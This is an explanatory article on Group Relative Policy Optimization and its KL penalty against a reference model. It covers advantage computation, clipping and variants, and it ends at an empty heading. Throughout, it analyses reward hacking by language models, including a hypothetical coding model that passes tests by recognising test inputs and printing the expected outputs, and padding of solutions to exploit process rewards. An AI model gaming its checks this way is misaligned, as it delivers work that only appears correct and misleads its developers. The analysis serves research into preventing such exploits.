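# Group Relative Policy Optimization and the KL penalty: how a reference model limits drift in fine-tuning, and whether it prevents reward hacking

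## The training loop and the three models in it

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method for fine-tuning language models. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *DeepSeekMath*, while training a 7-billion-parameter model at the Chinese company DeepSeek to solve mathematics problems. For each prompt, the method samples a group of responses, scores them, and adjusts the model to make the above-average ones more likely. In its original form, it also subtracts a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the model from the start of training. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Developers hope the penalty will keep the model's language intact as its scores rise and stop it from earning high scores by exploiting mistakes in the scoring. Whether limiting the distance can stop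 such exploitation or only delay it depends a good deal on how the parts of the training loop fit together.

### A language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 of them in OpenAI's GPT-2). Given a prompt and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program draws one, appends it and runs the model again, until an end marker comes up or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

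π_θ(y | x) = π_θ(y₁ | x) × π_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) × π_θ(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. The symbol θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training changes.

Nobody gives the model a correct response to imitate. The model produces its own responses, each response gets a score (the reward), and a policy-gradient method moves the weights in this direction:

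g = average over sampled responses of [ A × Σ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_t−1) ]

The gradient ∇_θ log π_θ is the direction of change in the weights that most quickly raises the log-probability of a token the model has just produced. The factor A, called the advantage, is how much better the response scored than some baseline. The update makes the response more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, and the further A is from zero, the larger the update.

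The baseline matters because raw rewards are often all positive. Suppose three responses score 7, 8 and 9. Without a baseline, the update makes all three more likely, including the worst, and only small differences in the size of the increase separate better responses from worse ones. Subtracting the mean, 8, leaves −1, 0 and +1. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models after pre-training, explains that a baseline that does not depend on the sampled response reduces the gradient's noise without changing its expected value. The expected value stays the same because the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to one, so subtracting the same amount from every reward has no effect on average.

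### Where the reward comes from, and how it goes wrong

When a task needs human judgement, such as deciding whether a story continuation sounds cheerful, developers train a reward model, a neural network that scores responses. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed labelers four responses to each prompt, had them pick the best, and trained a network to give that response the highest score. When a program can check the result, developers can instead use a verifiable reward, such as 1 if the final answer matches the known answer and 0 if not, or the outcome of running unit tests on code. Developers also use LLM judges, general-purpose language models that score a response using grading instructions.

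All of these are proxy rewards, imperfect stand-ins for the true reward, which is the quality the developers want. Reward hacking is gaining proxy reward by exploiting flaws in it, without the intended improvement in true reward. For example, if a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they finish per hour, some of them will hang up on difficult customers. They finish more calls without breaking the bonus rule, but the customers get less help.

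With human labels, the mismatch exists before training starts. When Ziegler and colleagues chose among four responses themselves, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with their hired labelers on only 38% of the sentiment comparisons and 46% of one set of summaries. A reward model trained on such labels learns the labelers' habits as well as their judgement.

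Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) reported an early example of reward hacking in text in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They trained chatbots on a reward that combined signs of an engaged human partner (positive sentiment, long conversations, laughter) with a bonus for asking questions. A bot trained only to maximise this reward asked a question in every turn and used the full 30 tokens each time, producing sentences like "where did you say to me?" Other bots in the study were penalised for KL divergence from the pre-trained language model. These wrote plausible and noticeably cheerful English, and the people who chatted with them rated them 14.0 to 14.7 points in total, against 11.9 for the question-asking bot.

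According to a footnote in the paper, the bots trained by reinforcement learning drew more of the rewarded reactions from people than the pre-trained model did, but their quality ratings were no better. So the penalty got rid of the gibberish but did not fix the flaws in the reward.

### KL divergence in both directions

For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the KL divergence is

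D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(outcome) × log [ P(outcome) / Q(outcome) ]

The KL divergence of a probability distribution P from another distribution Q is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio of the outcome's probability under P to its probability under Q. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

Because P does the weighting, the order matters. Putting the policy first gives the reverse KL, D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), an average over the policy's own samples. Putting the reference first gives the forward KL, D_KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), an average over the reference's samples. Take a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B. The reference gives each a probability of 50%, and after some training the policy gives A 90% and B 10%:

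Reverse KL: 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

Forward KL: 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats

The gap between the two grows in more extreme cases:

| Reference (A, B) | Policy (A, B) | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50%, 50% | 90%, 10% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 50%, 50% | 99.9%, 0.1% | 0.69 | 2.76 |
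| 99.9%, 0.1% | 50%, 50% | 2.76 | 0.69 |

In the middle row, the policy almost never gives response B, which the reference gave half the time. The reverse KL can hardly grow any further, since it would reach only log 2, or 0.693, if the policy dropped B completely. In the bottom row, the policy has started giving a response that the reference almost never gave, and the reverse KL is four times as large. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, part of a course that accompanies the textbook, uses the standard names for these tendencies. Minimising the forward KL is called mass-covering, because the model must spread over everything the target distribution covers. Minimising the reverse KL is called mode-seeking, because the model can concentrate on a few of the target's likely outputs and leave out the rest.

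GRPO's penalty is the reverse KL, so it is small when the policy drops an old behaviour and large when the policy adopts one to which the reference model assigns very low probability. It therefore strongly discourages reward hacking through gibberish, but only weakly discourages exploits that the reference model already produces occasionally.

The summarisation experiments of Ziegler and colleagues look like a case of reward hacking despite a KL penalty. They trained GPT-2 with the penalty to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. The resulting models copied whole sentences from the source 98% of the time for news articles and 71% for Reddit posts. Labelers still preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 84% of comparisons for news and 96% for Reddit. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers were using copying as a quick check for accuracy. The model already copied some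 of the time before fine-tuning, so it could learn to copy more without changing much. This was not pure hacking, though. When Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 29 of the news summaries and 26 of the Reddit summaries were accurate, compared with 6 of each before fine-tuning.

The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between policy and reference is a sum over tokens. The reverse KL is the average of that sum over the policy's responses. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 10 nats when they trained GPT-2 to write cheerful continuations of 24 tokens. At that divergence, a typical continuation (in the sense of a geometric mean) is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely under the policy than under the reference, which is a factor of about 1.5 per token.

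### PPO and the network that GRPO removed

GRPO is a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO gets its baseline from a second network, the value network, which learns to predict the reward still to come. When PPO is used to train a language model, the value network makes this prediction at every token, and the advantage is roughly the actual reward minus the predicted reward.

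Shao and colleagues objected to the value network for two reasons. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train to predict accurately at each token, because a reward model usually scores only the finished response. Instead of a value network, GRPO uses the group's mean reward as the baseline. It subtracts this mean from each response's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. A conventional PPO run on a language model uses four networks: the policy, the value network, the reward model and the reference. GRPO uses all but the value network, and with a verifiable reward it needs only the policy and the reference.

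GRPO kept PPO's clipping. Generating responses is slow, so PPO makes several updates on each batch. After the first update the policy is no longer the model that wrote the responses. That earlier copy is the sampling policy, π_old. PPO corrects for the difference with the ratio ρ = π_θ(token) / π_old(token), and maximises, for each token,

min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where clip replaces any ρ outside the band with the nearest edge of the band, and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Suppose the sampling policy gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the advantage is positive. Updates raise the probability until it reaches 0.12, where ρ is 1.2. Past that point the expression is flat, and this token stops pushing the weights. The minimum ensures that a token which has moved in the wrong direction still gets a correction.

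Schulman and colleagues tested the effect of limiting the size of updates on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was −0.39 with no limit and 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2.

### The sampling policy is not the reference policy

Clipping limits how far the policy can move in one batch, but not how far it can move over many. Each new batch starts with a fresh copy of the current policy as the sampling policy, and the clipping band is reset around it. The token whose probability rose from 0.10 to 0.12 can now rise to 0.144, and after ten batches it can reach 0.62 without leaving the band in any of them. Keeping the policy near its starting point requires a fixed point of comparison, which the reference policy provides.

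| Model | What it is | When it changes | Its role in the objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy, π_θ | The model in training | At every update | Produces the probabilities that training adjusts |
| Sampling policy, π_old | The copy that generated the current batch | With every new batch | Centre of the clipping band |
| Reference policy, π_ref | A frozen model, usually from the start of training | Never, or at occasional resets | Zero point of the KL penalty |

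Training code often stores the sampling policy only as the log-probability it assigned to each generated token. The reference model must remain available as a working network because it has to process every new response.

People easily confuse the two copies, and the terminology adds to the confusion. Lambert warns readers of the chapter's PPO code that the "old" log-probabilities come from the time of generation and not necessarily from the reference policy. Elsewhere, the chapter uses "reference", in quotation marks, for the sampling policy.

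The original PPO paper also proposes a KL penalty, as an alternative to clipping. This penalty measures distance from the sampling policy, so, like clipping, it limits only the current update. In the paper's robotics tests, the best version of the penalty scored 0.74, somewhat below clipping. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that a KL penalty between successive policies reproduces the gradient of the clipped objective exactly, provided its coefficient varies from sample to sample. On five simulated control tasks, the two methods' training curves were indistinguishable. None of this applies to GRPO's penalty, which measures distance from a model that does not move with the policy.

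In the run that introduced GRPO, Shao and colleagues made a single update per batch. The policy was still identical to the sampling policy when that update was computed, so ρ equaled 1 for every token and clipping had no effect. The KL penalty was the only term in the objective that restrained drift.

### How the penalty came to language models

KL control began as a branch of control theory in which a controller maximises a reward but is penalised for deviating from a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) brought it to sequence-generating neural networks in *Sequence Tutor*. They pre-trained a network on melodies, froze a copy, and trained another copy to follow rules of music theory while staying close to the frozen one. They applied the same method to text strings that encode molecules. They argued that hand-written rewards can rarely be trusted as the only guide, and that earlier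 methods let reinforcement learning overwrite what a network had learned from data. The dialogue experiments followed in 2019.

In the same year, Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to GPT-2 with a learned reward model and gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the outputs varied. In the story-continuation tasks, it was also part of the task, because labelers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. The penalty is also relevant to reward hacking because the reward model was trained on samples from the original language model. As the policy moves further from that model, its outputs look less like the reward model's training data. The penalty keeps the policy close enough for the reward model's scores to be meaningful.

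OpenAI trained its 2022 InstructGPT models using PPO, with a KL penalty at every token for diverging from a model fine-tuned on human demonstrations. In 2024, Shao and colleagues described this as the standard way to limit over-optimisation of a reward model. GRPO kept the penalty but moved it from the reward to the loss. Lambert reports that many recipes for training reasoning models have since dropped it.

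### One pass through the loop

The numbers below are the settings that Shao and colleagues used.

1. Sample. Take a batch of prompts, set the sampling policy equal to the current policy, and generate a group of G responses to each prompt. DeepSeekMath used 64 responses of at most 1,024 tokens.
2. Score. Run the reward model, the checking program or the judge on every response.
3. Compute the advantages. Within each group, subtract the mean reward from each response's reward and divide by the standard deviation. With one score per response, every token in it receives the same advantage.
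4. Compute the penalty. Run the frozen reference on the same responses, compare its probability for each token with the policy's, and estimate the KL divergence. At the very first update the two models are normally identical and the penalty is zero.
5. Update. Change the weights so as to raise the clipped advantage term minus β times the KL divergence, where β, the penalty strength, was 0.04. After one or more updates, return to step 1 with a new sampling policy and the same reference.

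## Computing the advantage of each response in a group

One formula covers steps 3 to 5 of the loop. In the form that Shao and colleagues published, GRPO maximises the average, over prompts and groups, of

(1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t [ min( ρ_i,t × A_i, clip(ρ_i,t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i ) − β × D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ]

The index i runs over the G responses in the group, t runs over the tokens in a response, and |y_i| is the length of response i in tokens. The ratio ρ_i,t compares the policy's probability for a token with the sampling policy's, and the min and clip come from PPO. The KL term is estimated from the same sampled tokens. Dividing the sum over t by |y_i| averages over the tokens of one response, and dividing the sum over i by G averages over the group, so each response has the same weight whatever its length. The KL term is inside both averages, so β penalizes divergence per token rather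 than per response.

The advantage A_i has no subscript t because every token in the response shares it. If a 1,000-token solution contains a slip that the model later corrects, the slip and the correction get the same advantage. Training relies on averaging over many responses, so that on balance tokens become more likely if they appear mostly in good responses and less likely if they appear mostly in bad ones. GRPO gives up PPO's value network, which can in principle distinguish useful tokens from useless ones within a response.

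### From rewards to advantages

As a formula, the advantage from step 3 of the loop is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

If a group contains eight responses to a mathematics problem, two correct (reward 1) and six wrong (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation is √[(2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8], or 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

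*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple rule for the advantages when rewards are 0 or 1. If k of the G responses are correct, each correct one gets √((G − k)/k) and each wrong one gets −√(k/(G − k)). These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by G. Code that divides by G − 1, as PyTorch does by default, gives +1.62 and −0.54 for the group of eight.

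GRPO computes advantages from the sizes of the rewards, not just their ranks. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. If the last reward is 10 instead of 4, the advantages become −0.85, −0.57, −0.28 and +1.70. The response that scored 3 still ranks second, but its advantage is now negative, so training makes it less likely. If a reward model mistakenly gives the 10 to a nonsensical response, training can therefore make a decent answer less likely along with the poor ones.

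The units of the reward cancel out, so 10, 20, 30 and 40 give the same advantages as 1, 2, 3 and 4. This removes the need to rescale rewards by hand, but it also magnifies tiny differences. Rewards of 0.70, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.71 give −1, −1, +1 and +1, as 0, 0, 1 and 1 would. If the difference of 0.01 is only noise in the reward model, the policy trains on that noise as strongly as it would on a real difference.

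### Rare successes and rare exploits

With one success in a group of sixteen, the successful response gets an advantage of +3.87 and each of the fifteen failures gets −0.26. The largest possible advantage in a group of G responses is √(G − 1), which is 3.87 for a group of sixteen and 7.94 for DeepSeekMath's groups of 64.

The calculation does not depend on how a response earned its reward. Suppose a coding model cannot solve a problem honestly, but 1% of its responses are programs that recognise the test inputs and print the expected outputs. A group of 16 responses has a 15% chance of containing at least one such program, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance. If one program in a group of 16 passes and the other fifteen fail, every token in the passing program gets an advantage of +3.87. On an easier problem, where half of the responses pass, the same exploit gets only +1. GRPO therefore reinforces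 an exploit most strongly on problems that the model cannot otherwise solve.

Training is also likely to sample an exploit soon, even if only 1% of responses use it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning models, describes training steps with 32 questions and 16 responses to each. If every response to every question had a 1% chance of using the exploit, 99% of such steps would include at least one response that used it.

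Lucky guesses benefit in the same way. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) estimates how many there are by assuming that a model either knows the answer or picks an option at random. On questions with four options, a model with 40% accuracy then knows the answer 20% of the time and guesses it another 20% of the time, so half of its rewarded responses are guesses. In the paper's experiments, GRPO training raised the accuracy of a 0.5-billion-parameter model by 7.2 points on MATH-500 (competition problems) and 2.7 on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), where the model has to produce the answer itself. On three benchmarks with a limited set of answers, accuracy changed by −0.2, +2.3 and +5.3 points. These results only loosely support the idea that guesses dilute training, since the 5.3-point gain is well above the gain on GSM8K. The paper's alternative rule gives every correct response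 an advantage of +1 and scales those of the wrong responses to balance, which would cut the advantage of a single correct response in a group of sixteen from +3.87 to +1.

### Groups in which every response scores the same

If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, the standard deviation is zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. Each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the gradient. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization*, object that GRPO therefore learns nothing from a prompt on which every attempt fails. In the original objective, such a group can still change the weights because the KL term remains and pulls the policy back towards the reference.

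For a success rate p, the chance that all G responses in a group succeed or all fail is p^G + (1 − p)^G. With 16 responses, this is 85% when p is 1% or 99%, 19% when p is 90%, and practically zero when p is 50%.

The same thing happens once an exploit takes over. If all 16 programs pass by cheating the tests, every advantage is zero and only the KL penalty changes the policy. As the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model, an honest attempt may eventually reappear in the group. If it fails the tests while the other 15 programs cheat and pass, its advantage is −3.87, so the reward strongly discourages the return to honest behaviour.

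DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO from ByteDance, discards unanimous groups and samples more prompts to fill the batch. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, calls these "unanimous, zero-gradient groups". That description is accurate for DAPO because it has no KL penalty. In a run with a penalty, unanimous groups still produce a gradient from the penalty, and a developer who adds the same filter discards those updates too.

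### Dividing by the standard deviation

Liu and colleagues proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), which keeps the subtraction of the mean but drops the division. An older method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), also has no division, and it compares each response's reward with the mean reward of the others. GRPO's group mean includes the response's own reward, so its baseline depends on the response being evaluated. RLOO's leave-one-out mean removes this dependence. Lambert shows that this changes only the scale of the advantage, since multiplying Dr. GRPO's advantage by G/(G − 1) gives exactly RLOO's.

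| Correct responses | GRPO (correct, wrong) | Dr. GRPO (correct, wrong) | RLOO (correct, wrong) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 16 | +3.87, −0.26 | +0.94, −0.06 | +1.00, −0.07 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73, −0.58 | +0.75, −0.25 | +0.86, −0.29 |
| 8 of 16 | +1.00, −1.00 | +0.50, −0.50 | +0.53, −0.53 |
| 15 of 16 | +0.26, −3.87 | +0.06, −0.94 | +0.07, −1.00 |

The division changes what training maximises when groups are large and rewards are 0 or 1. Dr. GRPO then maximises the average success rate p over prompts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives that GRPO instead maximises the average of 2·arcsin(√p). The slope of that curve is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1% or 99%. An extra percentage point of success therefore counts about five times as much on a prompt the model solves 1% or 99% of the time as on one it solves half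 the time.

Liu and colleagues treat this weighting as a bias. Lambert points out that removing it has a drawback, because the model may have the most to learn from a hard prompt with one or two correct responses. I think whether to remove it depends on how reliable the reward is.

The extra weight reinforces rare correct responses to hard problems if the answer checker is sound, but a checker with a loophole gives the same weight to the first response that exploits it.

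Small groups distort the advantage in the opposite direction, a problem that *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyses. Suppose the true success rate is 1% and the group has 16 responses. Groups without a success drop out, and in all the others the mean is at least 6.25%, more than six times the true rate. A success would have an advantage of 9.95 if it were calculated from the true mean and standard deviation, but calculated from the group's, it is at most 3.87. GRPO therefore underestimates the advantage of successes on hard prompts, even after dividing by the standard deviation.

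With 0/1 rewards, the standard deviation never exceeds 0.5, so dropping the division by it at least halves every advantage. If the developer leaves β unchanged, the KL penalty becomes at least twice as strong relative to the reward. AdamW, the usual optimiser, does not correct for this. It divides the gradient for each weight by a running average of its size, which makes training largely insensitive to the scale of the rewards, as Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*. But AdamW rescales the combined gradient, so the proportions of reward and penalty within it stay the same.

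### Long and short responses

The factor 1/|y_i| also biases training by response length. If two wrong responses each have an advantage of −1, and one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000, each token in the short response gets a weight of −0.01 and each token in the long one gets −0.001. As *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, training therefore penalises long wrong responses less per token than short ones. Among correct responses, it reinforces short ones more per token.

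Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, the maximum response length, instead of by each response's length. DAPO averages over all the tokens in the group. Lambert compares the three rules on two responses of 4 and 7 tokens, both with an advantage of 2. Under GRPO's rule, each token in the short response gets a gradient of 0.25 and each token in the long one gets 0.14. DAPO's rule gives every token 0.18, and Dr. GRPO's, with a maximum length of 7, gives every token 0.14. According to *A First-Principles Derivation*, Dr. GRPO's fix makes the gradient noisier.

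Averaging over all tokens creates a different imbalance, which Huang and colleagues call sign-length coupling. GRPO's advantages sum to zero, so the upward and downward pushes in a group balance if each response has equal weight, but weighting each token equally makes longer responses count for more. If the wrong responses are on average twice as long as the correct ones, the total push down is twice the push up. Huang and colleagues propose Balanced Aggregation, which averages over tokens separately within the correct responses and within the wrong ones, then weights the two averages by the number of responses in each set.

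Huang and colleagues tested the rules on two Qwen models (of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters) and two sets of mathematics problems, with 16 responses per prompt and 500 training steps. Averaged over the four combinations and six benchmarks, the best accuracy reached during training was almost the same for all three rules:

| Averaging rule | Best accuracy | Accuracy at the last step |
| --- | --- | --- |
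| Per response (GRPO) | 41.9% | 39.3% |
| Over all tokens (DAPO) | 42.1% | 38.4% |
| Balanced Aggregation | 42.2% | 40.2% |

The rules differ mainly in how much of the gain remains at the end of training, and even then by less than two points. Averaging over all tokens gave the 7-billion-parameter model a higher best accuracy than GRPO's rule did, but gave the smaller model a lower final accuracy. Huang and colleagues attribute this to response length. The 7-billion-parameter model's responses varied more in length, which makes weighting each response equally more harmful, while the smaller model had a wider length gap between its correct and wrong responses.

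Unequal weights also affect text that responses share. Suppose a correct response of 100 tokens and a wrong one of 200 open with the same sentence, and their advantages are +1 and −1. The opening did not determine which response was correct, so the two pushes on it should cancel. But GRPO divides each advantage by the response's length, which leaves a net push of 1/100 − 1/200 = +0.005 on each shared token. Fontana and colleagues find biases of this kind on shared opening tokens in all the group-based methods they analyse.

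### Clipping tokens or whole responses

With ε at 0.2, if a token starts with a probability of 0.10, the clip stops the downward push at 0.08 in a wrong response and the upward push at 0.12 in a correct one. The band is proportional to the starting probability, so it is narrowest in absolute terms for rare tokens. A token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the push stops, while one at 0.50 can rise to 0.60. DAPO raises the upper edge of the band from 1.2 to 1.28 times the starting probability and leaves the lower edge at 0.8, so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster. This encourages exploration, but it also lets the tokens of a rare exploit gain probability faster.

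DeepSeek set ε much higher, at 10, in the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1. The clipping band then runs from −9 to 11. A ratio of probabilities can't be negative, so clipping only takes effect when a token's probability rises more than elevenfold, and it does little to restrain drift. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a low ε cuts off the gradient for many tokens and hurts performance, while a high one may make training unstable.

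Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) replaces the token ratios with one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of the token ratios. Suppose one token in a correct ten-token response has doubled in probability and the other nine have not changed. GRPO clips the doubled token, so only the other nine contribute to the update. Under GSPO, the response has a ratio of 2^(1/10), or about 1.07, which is within the same clipping range, so all ten tokens contribute. Since the reward applies to the whole response, it makes some sense to correct for the whole response too.

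A more practical reason, given in *GSPO* (2025) by Alibaba's Qwen team, is that GRPO became severely unstable in long training runs and the models collapsed irreversibly. Lambert traces such instability to single tokens with extreme ratios, especially in mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. With one update per batch, as in DeepSeekMath, GSPO gives the same gradient as GRPO.

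Neither kind of clipping is a hard limit, because optimisers use momentum, which makes each update also continue in the direction of the previous ones. Fontana and colleagues show that when a run makes several updates on one batch, momentum can move the policy beyond the clipping band even though the clipped tokens no longer contribute to the gradient.

### Scoring the steps of a solution

Shao and colleagues also tried rewarding each reasoning step, which makes the advantage vary across the tokens of a response. A process reward model scores every step of every response. GRPO normalises each score by subtracting the mean of all the step scores in the group and dividing by their standard deviation. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later steps.

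For example, suppose one response has step scores of 0.9 and 0.2, and another has 0.5 and 0.8. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.274, so the normalised scores are +1.10 and −1.46 for the first response and −0.37 and +0.73 for the second. Tokens in the first response's opening step get the sum of its two normalised scores, which is −0.37 before rounding. Their advantage is negative even though that step had the highest score of all, because the sum includes the low score of the next step. Tokens in the second response's opening step get +0.37 despite that step's low score, because a good step followed.

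The sum also depends on the number of steps. Adding more steps with above-average scores gives a response's early tokens a larger advantage, whether or not the extra steps help solve the problem. If the process reward model readily gives high scores to safe, obvious steps, the policy could exploit this by padding its solutions with them.

### The early results and the comparison with PPO

Shao and colleagues trained an open 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH. Its accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese benchmark, although the training questions were in English. These were strong results for an open model of that size in early 2024. A year later, DeepSeek used GRPO with rule-based rewards to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics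 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Before-and-after figures do not show whether GRPO is better than PPO, but *DeepSeek-R1* compares the two directly. PPO came close to GRPO once the researchers had tuned PPO's λ, which controls how much a token's advantage depends on the value network's predictions for later tokens rather than on the reward the response finally earned. GRPO has no λ to tune. The comparison supports GRPO more as a simpler method that needs less compute than as one that reaches much higher scores.

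The gap is larger against rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which developers sample responses, keep the correct ones and train the model to imitate them. In *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), GRPO reached 77.8% on a test set, 10.9 points more than rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the same prompts. The difference stayed between 8 and 11 points whether or not GRPO generated more responses, so extra sampling did not explain it. Most of GRPO's gain came from problems that the original model solved occasionally and the trained model solved reliably.

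### Sharpening and new correct answers

That pattern is relevant to a wider dispute over whether GRPO teaches a model anything new or only sharpens it, by concentrating probability on answers it already gives. Researchers compare pass@1, the chance that a single response is correct, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. Sharpening raises pass@1, but when k is large, it either doesn't change pass@k or lowers it.

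In November 2026, Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, divided a model's single-response errors into four layers:

- errors that disappear when the model samples at a lower temperature, a setting that favours its likeliest tokens
- errors that disappear when the most frequent answer among many samples is used
- errors where the model does sample the correct answer, but a wrong one is more frequent
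- errors where the model never samples the correct answer

GRPO reduced errors almost exclusively in the first two layers. Errors in which a wrong answer outnumbers the correct one became more common, and the number of problems with no correct sample did not change. By this measure, nearly all of GRPO's gains came from sharpening rather than new correct answers.

Fan traces the sharpening to pass@1 itself. Let q(a) be the share of samples that give answer a, and a* the correct answer. Then pass@1 is q(a*), which splits into two halves:

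q(a*) = ½ × [ 2q(a*) − Σ q(a)² ] + ½ × Σ q(a)²

The bracket is a form of the Brier score, a standard measure of how good a probabilistic prediction is. The last term measures only how concentrated the answers are, so it grows whether they gather on a right answer or a wrong one. The algebra alone does not explain why wrong answers become more common, because in any single group with a correct minority, GRPO makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong majority less likely. Wrong majorities probably grow because all prompts share the same weights, so when training concentrates the model on the most frequent answer to easy prompts, where that answer is usually right, the effect spreads to prompts where the most frequent answer is wrong.

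Noukhovitch (2026), in *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, found a similar pattern while training the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on mathematics. The average score on 30 AIME problems rose steadily, but most of the rise came from problems the model already solved fairly often. After training, the model still failed all 32 attempts on most of the problems it had never solved in 32 attempts before training.

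In a smaller experiment, Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model through 13 checkpoints of training with verifiable rewards. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They interpret this as sharpening the model's existing ability, since it could already solve nearly all the problems before training. But sharpening alone would not raise the share of problems solved at least once, so training seems to have enabled the model to solve a few more.

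Sharpening matters for reward hacking because a method that mainly makes occasional rewarded behaviour reliable will do the same for an occasional exploit. The reverse KL penalty discourages such exploits least. Positive advantages seem to cause most of the narrowing. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* reports that training only on correct responses raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k at large k, while training only against wrong responses improved pass@k at every k up to 256 and often matched or beat PPO and GRPO.

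Group size also affects which solutions are reinforced. *F-GRPO* (2026) reports that groups of 8 gave a better pass@1 than groups of 2 on AIME 2025, but a worse pass@256. The paper suggests that an update can reward common solutions while missing rare ones, which may then lose probability to the solutions in the group. Suppose half of all responses are correct and 1% of all responses use a rare correct method. The chance that a group has mixed rewards but does not contain the rare method is 49% with 2 responses, 92% with 8, 53% with 64 and 8% with 256. The same arithmetic applies to an exploit that appears in 1% of responses. On prompts where honest success is common, moderate-sized groups will mostly miss the exploit, and training on them may make it less likely. But on prompts where everything else fails, only groups that contain the exploit provide any reward signal.

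## Working out which behaviour the penalised objective favours

GRPO reinforces a rare exploit most strongly on problems that the model cannot otherwise solve, but a single update moves the policy only a little. To see where many updates lead, we can find the policy that maximises average reward minus β times the reverse KL divergence. For a given β, this policy has an exact formula that depends only on each response's reward and its probability under the reference model.

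### The best policy is a reweighted reference

For one prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) × r(y) − β × Σ π(y) × log[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

where both sums run over all possible responses y. The reward r(y) equals β × log exp(r(y)/β), so it can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β × Σ π(y) × log[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)) ]

The product π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) is not a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum, Z, gives a distribution π*, and the objective becomes

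π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

J(π) = β × log Z − β × D_KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second costs nothing only when π equals π*, so the best possible policy is π* itself. Lambert calls it the "reward-tilted reference". When comparing two responses a and b, Z cancels:

π*(a) / π*(b) = π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) × exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

At DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's relative odds by e²⁵, or about 72 billion. The formula uses the divergence of the whole response, while GRPO averages over tokens, but it averages the reward term and the penalty in the same way, so the averaging cancels out for responses of similar length.

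### The reward as evidence

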